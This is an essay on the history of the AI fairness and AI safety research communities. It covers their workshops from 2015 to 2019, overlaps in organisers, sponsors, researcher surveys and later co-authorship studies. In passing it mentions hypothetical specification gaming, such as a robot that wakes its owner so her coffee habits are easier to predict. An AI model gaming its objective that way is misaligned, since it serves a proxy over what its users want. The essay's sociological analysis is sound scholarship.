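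Researchers could verify only small networks. The attendee mentioned a verified network with about 13,000 parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, when ordinary image classifiers had millions. That size fits the networks that Mykel Kochenderfer and colleagues trained for aircraft collision avoidance, which have 300 internal units. If each unit can be on or off, there are up to 2<sup>300</sup> combinations, a 91-digit number, and a proof has to rule out failures in all of them without checking each one.

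Fairness came up towards the end of the notes in connection with COMPAS, a program that American courts used to estimate whether defendants would reoffend. Critics had found it to be biased against black people. The attendee remarked that researchers had dozens of mutually inconsistent definitions of fairness.

Suppose a program predicts who will reoffend in two groups of 100 people. In group A, 50 people will reoffend, and the program flags 50, 40 of them correctly. In group B, 20 will reoffend, and it flags 20, 16 of them correctly. In both groups, 80% of its flags are correct and it catches 80% of reoffenders. But it wrongly flags 10 of the 50 people in group A who won't reoffend (20%), and only 4 of the 80 in group B (5%). Someone who won't reoffend is therefore four times as likely to be flagged in group A as in group B.

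No program can make all three figures equal unless its warnings are never wrong or the groups reoffend at the same rate, so somebody has to decide which kind of equality to give up. This choice is the part of fairness that fits worst under specification. Everyone can see that the developers of the robot that empties its bin meant something else, but with COMPAS, the defendant, the judge and the company that sells the program may want different things, and the word "intended" leaves open whose intention counts. Alignment researchers face the same difficulty whenever a system serves people who disagree, though it is easier to overlook when the example is a robot with a single owner.

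The attendee took away little from the tutorial except a gloomy picture of machine learning in decisions about loans, education and justice. Those are concerns of fairness research, so the two halves had partly merged, at least for this listener.

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021), a later scheme of this kind, sets out four areas: robustness, monitoring, alignment and systemic safety. Fairness is not a separate area, and the paper emphasises long-term risks and rare, extreme events.

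### Minding the Gap

"Minding the Gap: Between Fairness and Ethics" met at NeurIPS in Vancouver on 13 December 2019. Its organisers, Rubinov, Kondor and colleagues, wrote in *Minding the Gap* that fairness, ethics and safety have overlapping but distinct concerns and draw on disciplines as different as applied mathematics, philosophy and law. They blamed the resulting misunderstandings on "a high degree of linguistic slippage" and wanted to translate between the fields.

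Kroll, Kohli and Mulligan (2018) had raised the same problem a year earlier, in a NeurIPS tutorial on words such as fairness, accountability and transparency. These words have long histories in several disciplines, and computer scientists had reused them with other meanings. For example, a computer scientist might use "accountability" for the encrypted records that Ed Felten and Kroll had proposed at the first FAT/ML workshop, while a political scientist would want to know who has to answer for the decision and who can dismiss that person.

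In May, the description of the New Orleans event included fairness and privacy under "safety", but in December the Vancouver description treated safety as one field alongside fairness and ethics. Together, the two descriptions left it unclear whether fairness research counted as safety work.

The organisers promised to bring technical and non-technical researchers together on panels, and to present the latest algorithmic approaches to fairness and safety. They also wanted to move beyond "toy" problems. Their examples were the paperclip maximiser in safety, Bostrom's imaginary machine that turns everything it can reach into paperclips, and risk scores in fairness. Researchers in both communities might have objected to these examples, and some defendants had grounds to, because courts had used COMPAS risk scores to assess them.

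The programme was rather different from what the organisers had promised. It listed one invited talk, by Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, followed by five panels, an interview and a group activity, but no contributed talks. The panels covered how to understand AI, how to detect and document its effects, responsibilities, global implications, and solutions.

None of the 22 people on the programme was then known mainly for work on long-term safety. Bengio became a prominent voice on catastrophic AI risks only several years later. Many of the others were social scientists, such as Madeleine Elish, Alex Hanna and Mona Sloane. Kroll, Roel Dobbe and Lily Hu had worked on fairness or accountability. Jacob Snow was a civil liberties lawyer, and Meredith Whittaker, whom Sloane interviewed, had co-founded the AI Now Institute. Several panellists worked at Google, including Been Kim, who studied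 interpretability.

The panels did reach people whom a technical workshop would probably have missed. Fabian Rogers, who sat on two of them, was a Brooklyn tenant who had helped fight his landlord's plan to install facial recognition at their building's entrances. Suppose such a system wrongly locks out 1% of light-skinned tenants and 5% of dark-skinned ones. An engineer could meet a common definition of fairness by lowering the second rate to 1%. The landlord would still have a record of each time a tenant came or went, and the tenants would still have had no say in it.

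The best account of the discussion comes from Arthur, a company with an interest in the subject because it sold software for monitoring AI systems. Its co-founder Liz O'Sullivan was on the panel about responsibilities. In *Team Arthur at NeurIPS-19*, Dickerson (2019) wrote that many participants came from outside machine learning, and described long conversations about the gap between standard definitions of fairness and what practitioners want or can use. That is an issue within fairness work. Dickerson did not mention long-term safety, though he gave the workshop only a paragraph.

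The conference timetable did not help, because a workshop where researchers discussed their own past papers ran the same day elsewhere in the convention centre. ML Retrospectives' *NeurIPS 2019 Retrospectives Workshop Schedule* (2019) lists Liang, who had helped run two of the reliability workshops, as speaking there during Whittaker's interview. NeurIPS's *Panel* (2019) lists Bengio on a panel there that overlapped with the panel on responsibilities.

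### A common scheme or a discussion of differences?

The technical scheme did better at bringing fairness and safety researchers into the same sessions. It produced two mixed panels and a tutorial that a fairness researcher and an alignment researcher prepared together. Minding the Gap brought together fairness researchers, anthropologists, lawyers and an activist, which was arguably harder to do at NeurIPS, but its published programme included nobody representing long-term safety.

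The scheme also gave people problems to work on. Khani, Raghunathan and Liang could write a paper on both fairness and robustness, because each involves a loss that falls unevenly on groups. A discussion of vocabulary seems unlikely to have helped with that paper, or with the problem of a robot that wakes its owner to make her coffee habits easier to predict.

But the scheme made cooperation easy partly by narrowing what fairness meant. The organisers in New Orleans asked how to keep prejudice in the data out of the system. That is a question for whoever builds the system, and asking it takes for granted that someone should. Rogers and his neighbours disputed that. None of the twelve topics in the scheme was about who may deploy a system, who profits from it or who can refuse it. Clark and Hadfield's paper shows that the organisers were open to work on institutions, but it was one of 35 papers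 and concerned how to regulate AI companies, not what the people affected could do.

A more modest explanation is that organisers invite people they know. Half the organisers in New Orleans and both presenters of the tutorial worked at DeepMind, which had its own safety team. Three of the six organisers of Minding the Gap (Igor Rubinov, Emanuel Moss and Alexa Hagerty) were anthropologists. Safety researchers may have stayed away from Vancouver because the language put them off, or because nobody invited them. The programme would look the same either way, so three events are not enough to separate the effect of a strategy from the effect of personal contacts.

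The panel in New Orleans had asked for more social scientists, and seven months later social scientists met for a whole day at NeurIPS. The two workshops had no organiser in common, but Kroll and Been Kim were two of the few links between them. Kroll reviewed papers for the first and sat on a panel at the second. Kim co-wrote the paper on what rejected applicants could change, and joined O'Sullivan and Hanna on the panel about responsibilities.

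## How much did organisers and speakers overlap from one event to the next?

No one was an organiser, speaker or panellist at both 2019 workshops, and Kroll and Been Kim linked the two only loosely. A similar count can be made for the earlier events from their programmes and calls for papers.

The Jaccard index measures the overlap between two lists by dividing the number of names they share by the number of distinct names across the two lists. It is 0% if the lists have no names in common and 100% if they are identical.

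At the 2015 symposium, for example, the near-term panel had six members and the evening panel on research priorities had eight, according to CSER's list of the panels. Tom Dietterich and Cynthia Dwork sat on both, so there were 12 distinct people (6 + 8 − 2) and the overlap was 17% (2/12). The panel on human-level AI, held earlier that day, had five members. Four of them (Dietterich, Yann LeCun, Andrew Ng and Shane Legg) returned in the evening and made up half of the research priorities panel, an overlap of 44% (4/9). Dwork was the only evening panelist who had earlier sat on the near-term panel alone.

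These figures exclude moderators. Each moderated only one panel, so including them would add names but no matches, lowering the overlaps to 14% and 36%.

One person can change the result a lot when the lists are this short. If Neil Lawrence had also joined the evening panel, its overlap with the near-term panel would have been 25% (3/12). Without Dietterich, who sat on all three panels, the overlap would have been 9% (1/11).

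### From one event to the next

The count for whole events covers official organisers, panellists and people who gave talks. It leaves out poster presenters, reviewers and helpers such as Victoria Krakovna in 2015. Including moderators would not change the count, because each was also an organiser or a panellist.

| Events compared | Shared names |
|---|---|
| 2015 symposium and ICML 2016 reliability workshop | Dietterich, Liang, Weller |
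| ICML 2016 and NIPS 2016 reliability workshops | Liang, Steinhardt, Weller |
| NIPS 2016 and ICML 2017 reliability workshops | Hadfield-Menell, Steinhardt, Weller |
| NIPS 2016 reliability and 2017 alignment workshops | Dragan, Duvenaud, Goodfellow, Hadfield-Menell, Liu, Steinhardt |
| NIPS 2016 reliability and 2018 ethics workshops | Sculley |
| 2017 alignment and 2018 ethics workshops | none |
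| 2017 alignment workshop and Safe Machine Learning (2019) | Goodfellow, Hadfield-Menell, Krueger |
| 2018 ethics workshop and Safe Machine Learning | none |
| 2018 ethics workshop and Minding the Gap (2019) | Dobbe |

The eight events form 28 pairs, and the table shows the most informative ones. Six of the events had long-term safety researchers among their organisers or speakers: the 2015 symposium, the three reliability workshops, the alignment workshop and Safe Machine Learning. Of the 15 pairs among those six, 14 share at least one person. Of the 12 pairs that combine one of those six with either the ethics workshop or Minding the Gap, only one does.

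The one person in common was D. Sculley of Google, who spoke in Barcelona and helped organise the ethics workshop. His two talks in Barcelona were about scoring and debugging software, so his involvement does little to show that long-term safety researchers had become involved in the ethics workshop.

Roel Dobbe is the only person who links the ethics workshop to Minding the Gap, but both events also had links to the first FAT/ML workshop in 2014. Ed Felten and Hanna Wallach, who spoke at that workshop, took part in the ethics workshop, and Kroll took part in Minding the Gap. None of the FAT/ML speakers whom O'Neil named in 2014 appears in the known line-ups of the other six events.

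Safe Machine Learning had fairness researchers on its programme, including Silvia Chiappa, Ray Jiang and Himabindu Lakkaraju, but none of them had organised any of the earlier events or spoken at them.

Percentages make sense only where the lists are fairly complete. NIPS named 16 organisers and speakers for the Barcelona workshop, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also named 16 for the alignment workshop. Six people appear on both lists, or 23% of the 26 people named across the two. For the ethics workshop, NeurIPS named nine organisers and six invited speakers. One of these 15 people is also on the Barcelona list, or 3% of the 30 people named across those two workshops.

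Only the organisers are known for the 2016 and 2017 ICML workshops, so a percentage would be misleading. For example, the overlap between the 2015 symposium and the 2016 workshop comes to 16% (3/19), although three of the workshop's six organisers had been on the symposium's programme.

Matching names also takes care. The NIPS timetable gives only the surname "Liu" for a talk in Barcelona on covariate shift. This was almost certainly Anqi Liu, who spoke on the same subject a year later. Jat Singh, who helped organise a 2016 symposium on law, and Satinder Singh, who spoke at the alignment workshop, are different people.

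Leaving out poster authors probably matters more. Jan Leike co-wrote a paper for the Barcelona workshop and gave a talk at the alignment workshop, but is not among the six shared names because he gave no talk in Barcelona. Smitha Milli also had a paper in Barcelona before she helped organise the Sydney workshop. The alignment workshop had nine poster presenters who gave no talk. Adding them to its list without a matching list for Barcelona would lower the overlap from 23% to 17% (6/35).

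### Weller and the other regulars

Twelve people organised or spoke at more than one of the eight events. Adrian Weller did so at five, Jacob Steinhardt and Dylan Hadfield-Menell at four each, and Percy Liang and Ian Goodfellow at three each. Weller was the only organiser or speaker from the 2015 symposium who also had a role at the Sydney workshop or Safe Machine Learning, and he had one at both.

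Weller also organised events on privacy, interpretability and law, and a 2016 workshop on machine learning and society at another meeting, DALI, according to his list of past events. Of these, the symposium on law was the closest to fairness research. He ran it with Thomas Grant, Conrad McDonnell and Jat Singh at NIPS on Thursday 8 December 2016, the day before the Barcelona reliability workshop. His research group announced the two events together that August in *A symposium and workshops at NIPS with MLG organisers* (Cambridge MLG, 2016).

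The themes in Weller's call for papers, *NIPS 2016 Symposium on Machine Learning and the Law* (2016), were privacy, liability, transparency and fairness. Weller and his new co-organisers kept privacy and liability from the subjects advertised for "Algorithms Among Us" and replaced weapons and jobs with fairness and transparency. They also wanted to inform machine learning researchers about new legislation, including the GDPR, and to help lawyers and technical researchers shape better policy together.

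At least three fairness researchers spoke, and an attendee summarised their talks in *NIPS ML in the Law symposium 2016 notes* (gcr, 2017). Aaron Roth discussed labels that record arrests instead of crimes. He also argued that a lender only learns whether people repay if it lends to them, so a program may continue to lack data on the kinds of applicants it has rarely accepted. Krishna Gummadi explained that a program can minimise its total error and still make far more mistakes about one group than another. Sara Hajian spoke about finding discrimination, and wanted researchers to start from the legal definition of fairness instead of inventing their own.

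In the panel discussion, gcr noted the argument that people can contest a decision only if they can test it, and that testable decisions would also be more reliable. Weller's workshop the next morning was about reliability, but none of the three fairness researchers had a talk there. The workshop was in Room 113, and NeurIPS's *Machine Learning and the Law* lists the symposium in rooms 111 and 112.

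Roth may have been absent because of scheduling conflicts. ICML listed him as an organiser of a privacy workshop held on the same day as the first reliability workshop in New York. In Barcelona, someone named Roth, probably the same person, was an organiser of a workshop on adaptive data analysis held on the same day as the reliability workshop. Appearing at two workshops in one day was awkward but possible. Jennifer Hill was due to speak at a statistics workshop in a hotel at nine o'clock and at the reliability workshop at eleven.

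Lawrence took part in both of Weller's symposia. He wrote in *Post NIPS Reflections* (2016) that he chose his events in Barcelona because people had asked him to participate. A name that recurs in these lists may therefore reflect an organiser's invitation more than the speaker's lasting interest in the subject.

The 2015 symposium shares no names with the ethics workshop or Minding the Gap, but an interpretability workshop in Barcelona involved people from all three. Finale Doshi-Velez, from the symposium's near-term panel, and Rich Caruana, who later spoke at the ethics workshop, both gave talks there. Been Kim, later a panellist at Minding the Gap, was one of the organisers.

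Kim also worked with two of the regulars on interpretability. Kim, Malioutov and Varshney (2016) edited *Proceedings of the 2016 ICML Workshop on Human Interpretability in Machine Learning*, and Liang gave an invited talk at that workshop. In Sydney, Weller joined the three editors as an organiser and moderated a panel that included Kim, according to ICML.

Suchi Saria and Adarsh Subbaswamy taught a tutorial on reliability at the fairness conference FAT* in 2019. Saria is not on any of the known lists for the reliability workshops, but on the day of the 2016 reliability workshop she was due to be in Barcelona, on a panel at the same statistics workshop as Hill.

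Safety researchers also met at MIRI's 2016 series of talks in Berkeley, which Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute co-hosted. More than 50 people from 25 institutions attended, according to MIRI's *2016 summer program recap* (2016). Five of the 16 organisers and speakers at the alignment workshop 18 months later had taken part: Hadfield-Menell, Leike, Paul Christiano, Owain Evans and David Krueger. MIRI reported that the series had started collaborations and introduced people who had never met. The large overlap between the reliability and alignment workshops may therefore partly reflect friendships and projects that began elsewhere.

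Whether Weller connected two communities or belonged to both is a matter of judgement. According to his profile, he told the Future of Life Institute that he wanted AI to be "safe and ethical" and that he had attended its meetings in Puerto Rico and Asilomar. Unless he counts as a fairness researcher, in which case one helped run all three reliability workshops, the known organisers of those workshops included nobody clearly from the fairness side.

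Liang is also difficult to place, since he held a grant for long-term safety and later co-wrote a paper on unequal error rates. Krakovna treated the law symposium as near-term AI safety in her review of NIPS 2016 for the Future of Life Institute. By that definition, Roth, Gummadi and Hajian had all spoken at a safety event, and much of the separation between the communities would disappear.

### Who paid

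NIPS did not pay travel costs for workshop speakers, so organisers had good reason to look for sponsors. The workshop chairs, Balle and Cuturi (2015), offered only four free registrations per day. On those terms, the 11 speakers in Barcelona would have needed seven more registrations, as well as flights and hotels.

The Future of Life Institute co-sponsored "Algorithms Among Us", and Krakovna and Conn helped design the web page.

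The Future of Life Institute influenced the reliability workshops mainly through its research grants, which can pay for a researcher's time and travel without the institute being listed as a workshop sponsor. Steinhardt named no sponsor in the call for the New York workshop, but three of the six organisers (Dietterich, Liang and Weller) held grants from the institute. Two more, Andrew Critch and Jessica Taylor, worked for MIRI. According to the institute's *2016 Annual Report* (2017), its grant holders organised or took part in 87 workshops that year, more than two for each of the 37 teams it had announced in 2015.

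Steinhardt named three sponsors for the Barcelona reliability workshop. Two of them, CSER and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, also supported the law symposium. So did the law firm Clifford Chance, according to CSER's *NIPS 2016*. Neither call lists the amounts.

Sponsors are harder to identify after 2016. The call for the Sydney workshop lists none, and neither do the conference descriptions of the alignment and ethics workshops. The organisers may still have had outside money. Weller's call for the law symposium did not mention Clifford Chance either, perhaps because the firm joined later.

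No organisation devoted to fairness research appears among the named sponsors of any of these events. Organisations concerned with long-term risk did sometimes fund discussions of fairness. CSER, an institute concerned with human survival, helped pay for the symposium where Roth, Gummadi and Hajian discussed discrimination. Fairness researchers had no obvious counterpart to the Future of Life Institute or Open Philanthropy that could sponsor a workshop to bring the two communities together.

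## Who was in the audience, and what did machine learning researchers think?

The programmes for these events list the organisers and speakers but not the attendees, and no organiser seems to have published an attendance list. The only known head count is roughly 100 people at Safe Machine Learning in New Orleans in 2019.

### Attendance and rooms

Totals for whole conferences are easier to find. Krakovna put attendance at NIPS 2015 at almost 4,000, nearly double the year before, and Krakovna's review of NIPS 2016 gave almost 6,000. David Abel of Brown University recorded a lower figure for 2016 at the opening session of NIPS 2017. *NIPS 2017 Notes* (Abel, 2017) gives 5,000 registrations for 2016 and 8,000 for 2017.

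These totals are a poor guide to the audience at any single session. The IEEE Signal Processing Society's *A Brief Review of NIPS 2015* gives separate attendance figures for the tutorials, main conference and workshops, and someone who came for Monday's tutorials may have left before the workshops at the end of the week.

In 2015, *Algorithms Among Us* met in rooms 210 E and F. CSER posted videos of the sessions but no attendance figure. The best evidence comes from Brains, Minds and Machines, one of the two symposia held at the same time. Kreiman (2016), in *Neural Information Processing Systems (NIPS) 2015 Review*, estimated its audience at about 600 and described the room as completely full. That leaves up to 3,400 conference attendees who could have gone to *Algorithms Among Us*, the Deep Learning Symposium or neither. The audience for *Algorithms Among Us* could have been anything from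 a few dozen to more than a thousand.

Some people probably moved between the symposia. Kreiman mentions a panellist called Marcus at Brains, Minds and Machines. This was almost certainly Gary Marcus, who discussed human-level AI at "Algorithms Among Us" the same day.

The Barcelona reliability workshop was one of 28 that NIPS listed for the same Friday. If all 6,000 people at the conference had stayed and split evenly among them, each workshop would have had about 214, but attendance was certainly uneven. At the previous year's workshop on deep reinforcement learning, for example, Krakovna arrived half an hour early to get a place on the floor.

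### Choosing between rooms

Two talks scheduled for eleven o'clock that Friday would have suited the same listener. Jennifer Hill was due to speak in Room 113 on methods for working out what causes what, and Rich Caruana was due to speak at an interpretability workshop in a hotel. Caruana's examples included the pneumonia model, whose best-known error, about asthma, is a mistake about causes.

Krakovna thought only one of the two workshops, the one on reliability, covered long-term problems. A third workshop that day was about the public's views on machine learning and what they meant for researchers.

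Suppose 200 people were equally interested in interpretability and reliability, and half of them were in each room at eleven. The two audiences would have had nobody in common only because the sessions were scheduled at the same time, but someone comparing them might have concluded that they belonged to separate communities.

People could change rooms between talks or read the papers afterwards. Krakovna's highlights from that Friday include papers from both the reliability and deep reinforcement learning workshops.

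At NeurIPS in Montreal on 7 December 2018, even people who cared only about fairness had to choose between workshops held at the same time. The ethics workshop coincided with one on AI in financial services that had fairness, explainability and privacy in its title. The organisers of the finance workshop included a Veloso, probably Manuela Veloso, who had received one of the Future of Life Institute's 2015 grants. Another workshop, on causal learning, was partly about accidental patterns and biases in data, which its organisers blamed for "unreliable or unfair predictions". Including the security workshop, somebody interested in both fairness and safety had at least four workshops to choose from.

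The main conference divided attendees less strictly because it ran far fewer sessions at once. In 2017 it had two tracks. Abel heard Kate Crawford's keynote on bias on the Tuesday and counted it among his highlights. On the Wednesday he took notes on a paper about safe interruptibility and another, by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, about specifying rewards that lead to the right behaviour. He looked forward to reading the second paper properly.

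Abel spent the Saturday of Hadfield-Menell's workshop, "Aligned Artificial Intelligence", at a different workshop on hierarchical reinforcement learning, which breaks long tasks into smaller ones. He was plainly open to both fairness and safety, but someone who will spend half an hour on a subject at the main conference may not be interested enough to spend a whole day on it.

### What conference authors thought about safety

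Surveys give some idea of opinion among the researchers from whom these audiences were drawn, though they cannot show who attended. The earliest, reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017), covered researchers who had published at NIPS or ICML in 2015. It ran from 3 May to 28 June 2016, a period that included the first reliability workshop. Of the 1,634 researchers contacted, 352 (21%) replied.

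The survey team was not neutral. One member, Owain Evans, spoke at the alignment workshop the following year, and the Future of Life Institute and the Open Philanthropy Project supported the survey.

Among respondents, 48% wanted society to prioritise AI safety research more than it did at the time, and 12% wanted it prioritised less. But the question defined safety research broadly, as work aimed mainly at reducing the risks of AI rather than making it more capable. That could include studies of both discrimination in hiring and superintelligence, so the 48% were not all supporters of long-term safety.

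The answers about one of Stuart Russell's arguments are a better guide. Russell had warned that a highly advanced system may give people exactly what they ask for rather than what they want. Of those who answered, 70% thought this was at least a moderately important problem. But 63% thought working on it was less valuable at the time than working on other problems in the field, and only about 8% thought it was more valuable.

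This is close to Andrew Ng's position in 2015. He welcomed such work but thought it premature. His view on the value of starting work then was near the middle of opinion in the field, although his jokes about Mars made him sound like an extreme sceptic.

The four-fifths who did not reply may have had different views. The share of all 1,634 authors who wanted more safety research could range from about 10%, if none of the non-respondents did, to about 89%, if all of them did. The true share is probably far from either extreme, because the invitation did not mention the subject and the researchers offered payment to everyone who finished.

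Grace and colleagues also compared respondents with a random sample of authors who had not replied. They called the differences small, but respondents had spent an average of 8.6 years in the field, against 11.1 for the others, and 5% of them were women, against 10%. The gender difference matters for any conclusion about fairness, since a later survey found women twice as likely as men to name bias as their main worry about AI.

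Authors were also a minority of the people at the conference. Even if all 1,634, including those who had published only at ICML, had gone to Montreal in December 2015, they would have made up about 41% of attendees. Krakovna thought most people had come to learn and socialise.

Another survey covers the potential audience for the 2018 ethics workshop. In autumn 2019, 524 of 2,652 authors from NeurIPS and ICML 2018 (20%) responded, and two papers reported the results. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) found that respondents overwhelmingly opposed AI researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons, but objected less to other military work such as logistics. In *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), the median respondent put the chance of an extremely bad long-run outcome from human-level AI, such as human extinction, at 2%, compared with a median of 5% in 2016.

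Grace and a partly new team repeated the 2016 survey twice and published both sets of results in October 2025. The table uses the figures from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, which gives 49% for 2016 instead of 48%.

| Date of survey | Authors contacted | Replies | Wanted more priority for safety research |
|---|---|---|---|
| May–June 2016 | NIPS and ICML 2015 | 352 (21%) | 49% of 167 |
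| June–August 2022 | half of those at NeurIPS and ICML 2021 | 738 (17%) | 68% of 263 |
| October 2023 | six leading conferences and journals, 2022 | 2,778 (15%) | 70% of 1,329 |

The last column has smaller numbers because each respondent received only some of the questions. With samples of that size, the 19-point rise between 2016 and 2022 is about twice the margin of error, so it probably reflects a real change among the kind of people who reply. The further two-point rise after 2022 could easily be chance. The 70% is not a reliable estimate for the audiences of 2015 to 2019, because many authors in the 2023 sample had not yet entered the field.

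### Present harms and long-term risk in one questionnaire

In 2023, Grace and her colleagues asked 1,345 respondents how much concern eleven possible developments deserved over the next thirty years. False information ranked highest, with 86% choosing "substantial" or "extreme" concern, and 71% said the same of worsening economic inequality. By the share who chose "extreme", bias that makes injustice worse ranked sixth, just ahead of a catastrophe caused by a powerful system with the wrong goals.

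The central worries of fairness research and long-term safety therefore appeared together in the same survey, but this does not show that the same people held both. If 60% of respondents were worried about bias and 50% about wrong goals, the share worried about both could be anything from 10% to 50%. The anonymised answers are online, so anyone could calculate the true overlap.

In a small experiment that year, the team also showed an extra example of safety research, concerning bias in AI, to half of the people who answered the question about prioritising such research. The example made no difference to their answers. If many conference authors had thought of fairness as a distraction from safety, or as much more urgent, the example should have lowered or raised the result. However, respondents may have skimmed the examples.

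A survey from University College London produced a very different picture. In June and July 2024, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, asked authors of recent AI preprints, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" They sorted the answers into about fifty categories:

- malicious use: 10.6%
- misinformation: 8.8%
- loss of jobs: 7.1%
- bias: 4.5%
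- alignment and control: 4.0%
- inequality: 3.8%
- existential risk: 3.4%

O'Donovan and colleagues presented the last figure to counter the attention that extinction receives. They criticised Grace's surveys for asking researchers to put probabilities on catastrophe, as if researchers had special knowledge of the future, and pointed out that the organisation behind the surveys focuses on existential risk. Grace and colleagues had some evidence that their respondents were not mainly enthusiasts, since only about 10% said they had thought extensively about the social effects of smarter-than-human AI.

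Much of the disagreement comes from the form of the question. Someone who thinks five dangers deserve substantial concern can say so for all five in Grace's survey, but can name only one in O'Donovan's, and may well choose misinformation. The 3.4% who chose existential risk and the 4.5% who chose bias therefore exclude people who worry about those problems but chose another. About 8% chose bias or inequality and about 7% chose alignment or existential risk, so by this measure neither community could claim that most researchers shared its main worry.

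The London sample is large, but the 4,260 people whose answers the team analysed are only 4.3% of the 99,516 on the mailing list. The team reported a higher response rate, 7.6%, because it counted everyone who started the questionnaire. The list also included social scientists and people from other sciences who use AI, so it is a wider pool than NeurIPS and ICML authors.

Researchers who thought artificial general intelligence was inevitable were more likely than those who did not to name alignment or existential risk (5% against 1%). They were also more likely to name privacy (5% against 2%), which had been a near-term topic at the 2015 symposium. The privacy difference is small and covers only one category, but it is some evidence against the idea that concern about advanced AI crowds out concern about existing harms.

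Most researchers were not especially worried. In O'Donovan's survey, 87% thought the benefits of AI outweighed or balanced the risks. Pew Research Center (2025) surveyed people in the United States who had written for or presented at AI conferences in 2023 or 2024. It found that 15% were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, compared with 51% of American adults. If the workshops drew from the same pool, a typical listener may have belonged to neither community.

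Risk specialists answer differently. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated 24 risks in three rounds in late 2025. They gave 18 of them more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, such as over a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses, within five years if business continued as usual. The five risks they rated most severe included dangerous capabilities and false information. The research team chose participants for their expertise, so their answers are poor evidence of what conference authors think.

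*Studying People to Study AI* (2026) comes closest to putting the same questions to both communities. Researchers in AI safety and ethics rated four risk scenarios, and the only difference between disciplines was that governance specialists thought the risks more imminent than the other groups did. Technical researchers and those who study AI together with its social setting gave broadly similar ratings, but the second group preferred to investigate the risks by studying people. If the same was true a decade earlier, fairness and safety researchers may have chosen different workshops because they worked in different ways, even where they agreed about the danger.

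## Did the two communities work together afterwards?

A minority of people in the two communities worked together afterwards, but no joint paper, grant or project clearly began with a meeting at one of the events of 2015 to 2019. The best data on who works with whom start only in 2020.

### Who writes papers with whom

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, mapped co-authorship between AI safety and AI ethics, a field that includes fairness research as well as subjects such as privacy and copyright. They collected 102,329 papers published since 2020 at twelve conferences, including NeurIPS, ICML, AIES and FAccT (the current name of FAT*). The 2025 papers from NeurIPS and ICML came out too late to include.

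They searched the papers for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms. This produced many false matches, so they used a language model to discard papers that were mainly about something else. That left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. Papers with only safety terms counted as safety (2,874), those with only ethics terms as ethics (2,959), and those with both as mixed (609). They classified authors the same way, by adding up the terms in all of each author's papers.

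The co-author network included the 4,564 people with at least two papers, and 83.1% of its links were within one community. Safety researchers had 73.5% of their links with other safety researchers, and ethics researchers had 68.2% with other ethics researchers. Both figures are lower than the overall one because a link between the communities counts against each of them but appears only once in the total. The percentages imply about 277 links among safety researchers and 214 among ethics researchers for every 100 between the two groups, so 491 of every 591 links, or 83%, are internal. If two equally large groups chose co-authors at random, only about half the links would be internal.

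Roytburg and Miller concluded that more than four in five collaborations were between people who worked exclusively on one side, but I don't think their counts support that. Someone with only safety papers cannot have written a paper with someone who has only ethics papers, because the joint paper would have made at least one of them mixed. Links between the two sides must therefore involve mixed authors, who made up 51% of the network and whom the study presumably assigned to whichever side they leaned towards. That doesn't mean half the authors had joined both communities, since "explainability" counted as a safety term and "trustworthy AI" as an ethics term, and a single phrase could make an author mixed.

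The links between the communities seem to depend on very few people, mostly because prolific authors hold most research networks together. The best-connected 1% of authors, about 46 people, lay on 58.0% of the shortest chains of co-authors from a safety researcher to an ethics researcher. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the same 1% still lay on 52.9% of the chains, so the divide between the fields adds only about five percentage points.

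Safety and ethics researchers were also relatively far apart in the co-authorship network. Five or fewer co-authorship links connected 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs, compared with 21.5% when the labels were shuffled. The share was 23.6% for pairs of safety researchers and 15.0% for pairs of ethics researchers. An ethics researcher was therefore slightly more likely to be within five links of a given safety researcher than of another ethics researcher, which suggests that the ethics field was scattered as well as separate from safety.

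Roytburg and Miller used co-authorship rather than citations because they thought citations were a noisy sign of influence. Co-authorship doesn't measure how much each community read the other, which is harder to determine, since a critic who cites *Superintelligence* only to reject it has still engaged with it.

### What the studies count as safety

"Safety" in that study included robustness and explainability. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) and Serena Oduro of the Data & Society institute used a narrower definition centred on highly capable systems. They used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences from their titles and abstracts. Safety grew from 34 papers in 2020 (0.5% of the total) to 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%), when it overtook ethics, which had 1,213 papers.

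By then the two fields published mostly at the same conferences. Over the six years, 97% of safety papers and 66% of ethics papers appeared at general machine learning and language conferences. Sharing these conferences was not enough to produce much joint work.

Only 11% of safety abstracts mentioned harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of ethics abstracts. But few of the safety papers were about catastrophe. Only 28 of the 2,182 dealt mainly with controlling AI systems, scheming and deception, dangerous capabilities or biological risk. Nearly three quarters were about interpretability, attacking models to find their weaknesses, or alignment training. A typical safety author at these conferences may have had little in common with the people who met in Puerto Rico in 2015, so the co-authorship figures may not represent that community.

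*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compared papers by topic instead of by author. It covered 1,770 ethics papers from AIES and FAccT and 1,780 safety papers, most of them from 35 laboratories and various individual researchers. The ethics papers dealt more with injustice and harms that had already happened, and the safety papers with risks from future capabilities. Concerns about transparency, reproducibility and weak governance appeared in both. Some of the difference may come from choosing the ethics papers by conference and the safety papers largely by laboratory.

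### Why these studies cannot show what a workshop caused

All of these figures describe the years after the events, so a low level of collaboration in 2023 could be a large improvement on 2014 or no improvement. Roytburg and Miller have no data from before 2020 or on who attended which workshop.

Attendance lists alone would not show whether a workshop led to collaboration. If 10 of 100 people who attended a mixed workshop later wrote a paper with someone from the other community, compared with 2 of 100 who stayed away, the workshop may have brought them together, but people who already wanted to work across the divide were also more likely to go. If the organisers had more applicants than places and chose attendees by lottery, a researcher could compare the applicants who got places with those who did not. None of the organisers is known to have done this.

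### Socially responsible language models

By 2023 both communities were studying large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Stanford HAI's report *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (2024) describes a two-day meeting at Stanford in November 2023 that brought together safety researchers and researchers on fairness, accountability, transparency and ethics (FATE). A month later, NeurIPS hosted the first workshop on Socially Responsible Language Modelling Research (SoLaR).

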